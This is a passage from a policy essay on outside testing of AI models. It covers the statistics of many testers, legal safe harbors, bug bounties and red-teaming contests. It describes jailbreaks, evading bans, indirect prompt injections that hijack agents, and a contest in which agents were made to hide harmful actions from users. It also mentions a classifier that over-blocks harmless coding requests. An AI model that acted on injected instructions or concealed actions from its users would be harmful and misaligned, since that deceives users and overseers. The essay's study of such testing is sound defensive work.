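Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about how much anyone can learn by testing a model in isolation. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the recipient is a customer or the target of a scam, so they would rely more on email filters and other protections outside the model. They also see limits in benchmarks, since passing the bar exam is very different from doing a lawyer's job. They want legal protection for researchers and more evidence from real use, including incident reports. Their essay *AI Safety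 Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that third parties should lead red teaming and use it to give early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. This supports independent testing much more directly than anything in Buterin's d/acc essays.

Their argument for many testers works better for scams than for harms a model can carry out itself. Government testers found that Kimi K3 could attack weak networks largely on its own, and defenders would want to know that before the first real attack.

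### Measuring AI without controlling its release

These groups mostly resist letting a government decide which models a developer may release. They object to government measurement less than their rhetoric might suggest. Mozilla's signatories wanted regulators to have better monitoring tools. Hugging Face joined the research consortium that NIST set up around the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise in government, and Buterin liked what the UK was doing.

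California's bill SB 1047 exposed the disagreement in 2024. It would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before releasing models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made them liable if they took too little care. The governor vetoed it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had jointly written to legislators with concerns about its effect on open-source development. Howard argued that the law should cover the deployment of a model in a product, not the release of its weights. Buterin disagreed that the bill threatened open source, because the cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models. He later criticised the bill for being too closely tailored to the technology of the time.

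Buterin would also go much further than SB 1047 in an emergency. His soft pause would give three bodies power over nearly all the world's advanced computing, which is hard to reconcile with Howard's fear of concentrated control or with Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to single points of failure. Because all three bodies must sign, one can't easily favour its friends, but any one of them could stop every chip by refusing.

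### The arithmetic of many testers

The technical case for distributed evaluation is that more testers find more flaws. Suppose that *n* people test a model independently, and each has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. One tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

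If 100 testers each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding (*n* = 100, *p* = 0.02), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. With ten such testers, it is only about 18%. A single expert with a 50% chance would be as likely to succeed as a group of about 34 of these testers.

The calculation assumes that testers fail independently of one another. In practice, they read the same papers and copy each other's prompts. If the hundred testers belong to ten groups, and everyone in a group uses the same method and gets the same result, there are effectively ten testers and the chance falls back to 18%. Automation doesn't necessarily help, because a thousand runs of the same AI auditor are likely to miss the same problems.

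The average chance of finding a flaw can also be misleading when all the testers miss the same kinds. If one flaw in ten is familiar, and each tester has a 20% chance of finding a familiar flaw and no chance of finding any other, the average is still 2%. But a hundred testers will find nearly all the familiar flaws and none of the others, so their chance of finding a flaw picked at random is about 10%, well short of the 87% they would have if each had an independent 2% chance of finding any flaw.

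Limited access can make *p* exactly zero, and the formula then gives zero for any number of testers. Volunteers can't test a model that a company keeps for internal use, or inspect the company's internal monitoring. If public users could detect 40% of a model's serious flaws, and each tester had a 2% chance of finding any one of those, a hundred testers would be expected to find about 35% of all the serious flaws, and no number of testers could find more than 40%.

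More testers produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries. If each of a hundred testers has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, there is an 87% chance of at least one false report, which someone competent would have to check.

Past a certain point, adding a tester with a different method, language or kind of access is better than adding another who works like the rest. Buterin's experience with Ethereum suggests that this variety won't appear by itself. In 2023 he described efforts to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, which he credited to deliberate coordination rather than the market. Evaluators who rely on the same popular benchmarks would probably need similar coordination to diversify.

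### Open weights as a form of access

Releasing a model's weights gives many people deep access at once. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals, study its internals and repeat a test as often as they like. They don't need a contract, and no company reviews what they publish. But open weights usually come without training records or any chance to question staff. Pythia, which has public training data and checkpoints, is therefore a much better subject for research than most open-weight models.

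Fewer people can use this access than the word "open" implies. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the main benefits of open models, such as privacy and the freedom to fine-tune them, apply only to models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Hardly anyone can run or modify the larger ones at home. He was arguing that regulators should exempt small models, but the same hardware requirements limit how many people can thoroughly test a large one. Evaluators with enough money can rent the hardware, as CAISI did.

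The best open-weight models also trail the frontier by some months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Testing an open model therefore can't give early warning of a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed one. But it helps researchers develop methods they can later use on closed models, and it gives defenders a good idea of what any attacker can now download.

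The most serious drawback is that nobody can undo a release. A company that discovers a flaw in a model can change or withdraw the version on its own servers, but not the copies other people have made of the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and other tools such as web search already make possible. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

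Marginal risk is a sensible standard, but someone has to estimate it before release, when only the developer and its invited testers have the weights. Everyone else's findings come too late to inform the decision to release. So good private testing before release matters more for a developer that plans to publish its weights than for one that doesn't.

### Objections and replies

Some of the knowledge testers need is dangerous. Publishing questions about making pathogens, along with a marking scheme, could help an attacker. Sharing the material confidentially with many testers isn't much safer. If each of a hundred testers had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

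Buterin wants to reduce biological risk in general by making society harder to attack, with better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks. Another approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from groups including EleutherAI and the UK institute filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering is less useful against an attacker who already has the right documents. Neither approach justifies opening the most sensitive weapons tests to everyone, and it makes sense to leave those to a small number of cleared testers.

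Distributed testing also wastes effort. In the example with a hundred testers, an average of 98 miss the flaw. If the flaw is easy enough that each tester has a 50% chance of finding it, about fifty report the same thing. Serious evaluations also take a lot of preparation, which a single institute could do once.

Some of this duplication is useful because it catches errors. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, were less favorable than the developer's own. Sharing software, such as EleutherAI's free tool for running benchmarks, reduces the cost of each new evaluation. But it also makes evaluators more alike, and the arithmetic shows how much less useful that can make having many of them. Some duplicated work is therefore probably worth accepting to keep evaluators different, even if part of it is wasted.

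A different complaint is that "defensive" is too vague to guide anyone. The economist Glen Weyl told Big Think that he doesn't find the distinction coherent, because it depends on who is defending themselves and from what. In AI testing, for example, a criminal can use the same jailbreak that a researcher reports to a company, so teaching more people to test AI systems also teaches more people to attack them. Supporters can correctly reply that criminals will look for jailbreaks anyway, but the case for testing then depends on honest researchers finding flaws sooner than criminals do and on companies fixing them quickly.

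It is also unclear who would pay. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety is often a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and that Buterin had not specified how markets should change. Buterin has since proposed "deep funding" for open-source projects, in which human jurors compare a small sample of projects and judge how much each contributed to some result, and competing AI models extend those judgements to the rest. This might work for shared testing tools, but it would be harder to use for evaluators whose most valuable work is confidential.

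Finally, a crowd that finds a problem may not be able to deal with it. Big Think notes that in a distributed system it can be hard to tell who should fix a failure, or who has the authority to step in when a local risk becomes a general one. Buterin ran into a similar problem when he advised Gitcoin, a platform that uses matching funds to support public projects. He proposed letting people pay to reduce the money a harmful project received, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward good work, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

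## Legal protection for outside researchers

Distributed testing relies on volunteers and academics who test AI systems without a company's invitation. A company can close these researchers' accounts, sue them for breach of contract, or claim that they broke laws against hacking and piracy. The two main US laws of this kind are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Many researchers want a safe harbor, meaning a promise or law that protects people who test a system in good faith.

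### The risks in one imagined study

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a popular chatbot will help someone harass a former partner, and whether its safeguards work as well in Zulu as in English. She has no agreement with the developer. She plans to report any flaws she finds to the company and then publish her results.

An outside researcher opens an account and accepts the terms of service, a contract that usually includes a usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for example, prohibit using its services for threats, intimidation or harassment, and OpenAI warns that anyone who circumvents its safeguards may lose access. Under a policy like that, a researcher testing whether a model will help with harassment breaks the rules with her first prompt, whatever her reasons, and an automated filter cannot distinguish that prompt from a stalker's.

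The most likely consequence for a researcher who breaches a company's terms is a ban. For a serious enough violation, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. The researcher could then lose tools she needs for unrelated work. The company could also sue her for breach of contract, though it would probably struggle to show that some test prompts had cost it much money.

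Suppose a researcher is testing a chatbot that refuses most of her requests, so she writes jailbreaks. She spreads her prompts over several accounts to get around a usage limit, and when the company bans her, she signs up again with a different email address. The company might sue her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, so that people who are allowed to use a system don't violate the Act merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A claim based on the jailbreaks alone would therefore be fairly weak. Coming back after a ban is riskier, because the company has withdrawn its permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to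 stop.

Suppose also that the company's phone app contains a small encrypted model, and she decrypts it to find out whether the refusals come from the model or from a separate filter. Encryption controls access to copyrighted software, so decrypting the model could violate section 1201. Federal rules exempt good-faith security research, but a study of harassment may not count as security research. Publishing her decryption software could also violate section 1201's separate ban on distributing such tools.

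### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had already suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised images. It gave him no warning or refund, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

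Longpre and colleagues also reported that researchers chose tamer topics as a result, such as text rather than offensive images, and that some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested.

The evidence for these wider effects is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the team and their colleagues, which they acknowledge leave out people who were deterred from doing such research at all. They found that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Their examples of legal threats come largely from computer security and social media research, although they note that OpenAI responded to a lawsuit from the *New York Times* by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Bans therefore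 seem to be the more immediate problem, but nobody knows how much research the fear of a lawsuit has prevented.

Longpre and colleagues drafted two commitments for AI companies to make. Their paper accompanied an open letter that, according to ARVA's *Safe Harbor Letter*, asked companies to protect good-faith research and give researchers fairer access.

The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim for bypassing its protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

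Under the technical safe harbor, a company would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an access programme with independent review of proposals, and it could not reject research for being against its interests. It would also run a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly restricted.

In return, researchers would accept the duties that security researchers already follow:

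- They would test only the systems the company has listed as open to testing, without disrupting them or harming users.
- They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The confidentiality period gives the company time to fix a flaw. It also helps preserve researchers' independence, because the company cannot permanently block publication unless publishing the details would be illegal.

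### What companies promise

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues surveyed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to an account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

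OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope was unclear. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

OpenAI's more recent terms give safety researchers some support but still leave them exposed. Its October 2025 usage policies link to an appeal form but keep the warning about circumventing safeguards. OpenAI has also offered some safety researchers early access to its services, but its *Early access terms* let it read their prompts and withdraw features without notice.

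Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise no legal or technical retaliation, such as lawsuits or account bans, against independent external evaluators for testing their released models or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal, including following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Developers set the criteria by which evaluators get access, so the promise may not help someone who simply opens an account and starts testing.

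In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organisation can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on earlier protections for security researchers. An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* waives the terms that would interfere with the research and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its technical protections. The statement covers the search for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". That would include the harassment study, which a policy limited to security flaws, such as IBM's (2025), might not cover.

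HackerOne's text closely matches the legal safe harbor of 2024 but includes much less of the technical one. An organisation that adopts it waives the terms that are the usual grounds for a ban, but doesn't promise an appeal or promise to restore an account its automated systems have closed. The organisation also can't authorise tests of anyone else's system. If a bank adopted the statement for a chatbot built on another company's model, the bank could promise not to sue, but the model's developer could still ban or sue the researcher.

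### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is hindering a lawful use. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on legal protection for security research, asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs.

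The petition had support inside the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, favoured an exemption similar to the one for security research. Trade groups for app developers, entertainment companies and makers of disc encryption opposed the petition. One of their lawyers argued that an exemption would not help any researchers who were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, because the Office has no power over contracts.

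The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she narrowed the request to research on generative AI systems that companies run as online services. She accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright. But she found that the restriction came from the companies' terms of service, so she recommended refusing the exemption and suggested that Congress might wish to act.

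Her reasoning gave researchers some of what they wanted. Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption at the hearing, and Tanvi Chopra explain in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that the Office does not think three common techniques violate section 1201: jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of prompts. The imagined researcher used all three, so her main remaining problem under section 1201 would be decrypting the phone app. But the Office's view doesn't bind the courts or protect researchers under the CFAA, where the new account is probably her greatest risk.

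In the round now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The planned renewals include the security research exemption, as Gayed (2026) notes in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. The Office has sorted requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

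Petitions closed in August 2026, so AI researchers can gain a new exemption in this round only if one of the ten classes already covers their work. An exemption for AI research would help the researcher who decrypts the phone app, but it would not stop a company from banning her. The process may also change, because in June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to overhaul the Copyright Office. Mullin (2026) criticises the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*.

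### Telling good faith from misuse

A researcher and a stalker can send a chatbot the same prompt, so a company can't judge good faith from the prompt alone. They differ mainly in what they do with the answer. Longpre and colleagues therefore make protection depend on the person's conduct, which a company or court can assess afterwards. A stalker who used the chatbot's advice would have broken the conditions for protection, so claiming to be a researcher wouldn't help.

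This works better for lawsuits than for bans. A company considers suing only a few people and has time to investigate each one, but it may ban thousands. Suppose it bans 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking, of which 100 belong to researchers, and everyone appeals, claiming they were doing research. If reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly, they will restore the accounts of 95 researchers and 495 other people. About five in six of the restored accounts would belong to people who weren't doing research. In practice many abusers wouldn't appeal, and a company could ask for evidence such as a research plan written before the ban. But a lenient appeals process could still readmit many of the people the company most wants to keep out.

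Approving researchers in advance avoids much of this problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organisation would vouch for its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through its access keys. They cite a similar arrangement in which the University of Michigan handled researchers' access to Meta's social media data. But an organisation responsible for misuse may become cautious about whom it approves, and an artist like Southen may have no institution to vouch for him. Companies could also choose only a few friendly partners, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge is a serious limitation.

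A legal safe harbor also needs a way to settle disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company does not have sole discretion over this. A company that has just read an embarrassing report about its product is a poor judge of the researcher's motives. HackerOne's statement defines good faith in some detail but names no independent body to apply the definition, and it tells researchers to ask the organisation when they are unsure. For disputes in ordinary security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers both sides to common best practices. AI researchers have fewer settled practices to appeal to. Longpre and colleagues found that these researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used.

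A court would be more independent, but it is slow and expensive. The harassment researcher might have a good defence but be unable to afford to use it. An independent panel that both sides agreed to in advance would be a sensible compromise, particularly for bans, where a researcher needs an answer in days.

### Protection and access

A safe harbor protects researchers from punishment but gives them hardly any new access. Longpre and colleagues point out that someone testing the public product often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The company can also change the model halfway through a study. Their technical safe harbor would make it easier to get and keep an account, but their proposal mainly concerns models already released.

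Legal protection could therefore increase the number of testers and encourage them to try prompts they now avoid. But it would not give testers access to models that a company uses only internally, and a waiver of the usage policy would not have given METR the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails.

### Voluntary promises and statutes

A company can waive only its own claims and penalties. Prosecutors, other companies and people harmed by a test can still take action. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it may not cover a study of harassment or discrimination.

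| Protection | Account bans | Lawsuits by the company | Criminal charges | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's legal safe harbor | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | The company changes its policy |
| Company's technical safe harbor | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | The company changes its policy |
| Justice Department policy | Not covered | Not covered | Federal CFAA charges over security research | The department changes its policy |
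| Section 1201 exemption | Not covered | Section 1201 claims over breaking locks | Section 1201 charges over breaking locks | It expires after three years unless renewed |
| New statute | Covered if the law says so | Covered if the law says so | Covered if the law says so | Legislators repeal or amend it |

The biggest gap in company promises is content that is illegal to create. In some countries, a researcher who prompts an image generator for sexual images of children may commit a crime even if they do it to test its safeguards, and no company can waive that law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide clear guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors, which might need legislation.

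In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The amendment would allow important work that is otherwise too legally risky, but ministers would choose who could do it. A short list of approved testers is probably right for material this harmful. It would be a poor model for ordinary research on discrimination or harassment, because a government could exclude its critics.

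People who prefer outside testers because they distrust government have less reason to object to a more general statute. Legislators would define good faith and courts would apply the definition, but no agency would choose the tests or control the results. This is close to the rule-setting role that Buterin would give governments. The statute would also protect researchers who test the systems of companies that refuse to promise them protection, and a company could not withdraw that protection after an embarrassing finding.

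The main disadvantage of changing the law is that it takes time. Geiger and Chopra note that legal protections for security research took several years of persistent advocacy. Legislators could also define good faith too narrowly, for instance by limiting it to security flaws or to researchers at recognised institutions. Companies can act much sooner, and a promise not to sue or ban researchers, with an independent body to settle disputes, would cover most of the harassment study. Researchers would still need a change in the law to decrypt another company's software or create illegal images.

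## Bug bounties and shared reporting of flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report a defined kind of flaw. Google has run bounties for its software since 2010, and the largest AI companies now run them for AI products too. A bounty goes further than a safe harbor, because the company invites the research and pays for it. In exchange, the company decides which flaws count, how much to pay for them and, usually, when the researcher may talk about them.

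### From scope to publication

Anthropic's security bounty follows the usual steps. Anthropic first defines the scope, which covers its infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations. A researcher tests from an account with a HackerOne email address and sends a report detailed enough for staff to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three working days, and it alone decides whether the flaw is real. It pays only the first person to report a given flaw.

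Anthropic then fixes the flaw as far as it can. The researcher may tell other companies about similar flaws in their products, but must not disclose this one until Anthropic agrees in writing. Anthropic sets no deadline of its own for agreeing, whereas the 2024 safe harbor proposal would usually have let researchers publish after 90 days.

A bounty for jailbreaks also needs a clear test of success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that used a single prompt to get the model to answer five biological safety questions written by the company, without setting off its moderation system. OpenAI chose the participants from those who applied. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Everyone it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

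### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Reports of flaws in AI models can be hard to validate because a model, unlike most software, may respond differently to the same input. An attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws. It pays for indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

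Reviewers can check whether an attack meets the 50% rule, but the rule is a poor measure of harm. An injection that works 10% of the time would fail the test, yet if 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. Reviewers may also reject an attack that meets the rule, because one that works half the time has only a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts.

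Models from different companies often share the same flaw, and it isn't always clear whom a researcher should tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A flaw in a model offered through an API also affects every business that has built a product on the model.

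Fixing a flaw is also harder. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Their report prompted the export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. It addresses only one technique, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

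Some security specialists think people exaggerate these differences. At the Stanford workshop, Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software ones. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. That is good evidence that ordinary bounties suit the software around a model, but little evidence that they suit the model itself, where nobody can trace a flaw to a faulty line of code.

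### What the companies pay for

Most companies have responded by paying the public to report flaws that resemble software bugs. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Woods and Li examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

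Many of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied give reasons for their exclusions. Meta objected that some flaws "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Other companies saw no security impact. These are fair reasons not to treat a jailbreak as a software bug, but a jailbreak can still cause harm. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 real incidents and found that most involved unsafe content, which the policies cover least consistently.

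The main bounties for flaws in AI models and agents differ mostly in who can enter:

| Programme | What it pays for | Who can enter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | The public | From $250 |
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $50,000 |
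| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Approved or invited researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models | The public | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cyberattack skills. Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak rose from up to $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 by May 2025.

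OpenAI's separate security bounty now offers up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding about its software, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The maximum with bonuses is more than three times what OpenAI pays for a jailbreak that could help someone misuse biology. Payouts depend on how hard a flaw is to find as well as how much damage it could do, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about biology, but it does give skilled hackers a good reason to look for software flaws instead.

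Few results have been published. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects or why, so outsiders can't rule out that too few people took part or that the company was reluctant to pay.

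Google has paid out more. By October 2025, researchers had earned over $430,000 for finding flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that one invitation-only event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the two totals count the same things, nearly all the money came from that event rather than the open programme, and perhaps went to a small group.

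Open programmes also receive large numbers of bad reports, since anyone can now ask an AI model to write one. Google froze its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 amid such reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Anthropic closes AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and requires a working demonstration with every submission. That requirement saves reviewers time but shuts out users who notice something worrying and don't know how to reproduce it.

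### Public competitions

Competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers build the tests and judge the entries. An early one took place at the DEF CON 31 hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to make eight language models produce unwanted output. Later competitions have focused on agents, which can do more damage than chatbots.

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, ran one of the largest such contests with the UK institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and had to follow rules, such as keeping a patient's records private. Contestants tried to make the agent break a specific rule without knowing which of 22 models they were attacking. Automated judges scored the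 attempts, and experts from the UK institute could settle appeals.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on the models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on the others, so the companies' models shared weaknesses.

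The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. Many of those attacks were variations on the same idea, so the cost per new flaw was higher, but this was still a cheap way to collect evidence about 22 models at once.

In a second, harder competition in late 2025, contestants also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

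The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which worked on an open-weight model and on none of the closed ones. This is a sensible compromise because anyone can read the success rates and the people who can fix the flaws get the details.

Gray Swan has held more rounds since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists those up to August 2026. In October, Gray Swan began its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. But in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to take part. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer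 from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, so Gray Swan now offers training for beginners.

Sponsors still limit what the public can test. Fredrikson told Kahn that the public contests use only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without safeguards for AI companies, but in private, with vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

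### What an unclaimed prize proves

A company may take an unclaimed prize as a sign that its safeguards work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and a 30% chance that the bounty would find it if it did. If nobody wins, the chance that one exists falls only to 41%. If the bounty had a 90% chance of finding it, an unclaimed prize would lower that figure to 9%.

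When testers fail to break one version of a system, the result can make people too confident about a later version. To test a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic invited people to find one jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. In February 2025, the company opened a later version to the public for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had changed the system between the two tests so that it refused fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to break.

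The size of the prize also affects whether experts try. Someone who expects to spend 200 hours on a jailbreak, and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, gives up $20,000 to try. To break even, she needs an 80% chance of winning a $25,000 prize, or a 40% chance if the prize is $50,000. So a prize can go unclaimed because experts thought the target was too hard for the money. That is some evidence of robustness, but a criminal or a hostile state may have far more to gain from a jailbreak than the prize.

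Secrecy is the most serious problem for independence. A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to warn anyone if the company does nothing about a flaw. Companies can rightly reply that nobody should publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but that doesn't justify keeping the basic results secret. A company could publish how many people took part, how long they spent, how many succeeded and what it paid them without revealing any prompts. Gray Swan already publishes most of this for its competitions.

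A bounty run by someone other than the developer is another way around the company's control of scope and price. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, buys reports of jailbreaks in many companies' models. It said it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's made headlines. That count is 0DIN's own, and 0DIN has an interest in making jailbreaks seem common. The count is also compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But an outside buyer can publish a count that the developer might have preferred to keep private.

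### Passing a flaw to everyone it affects

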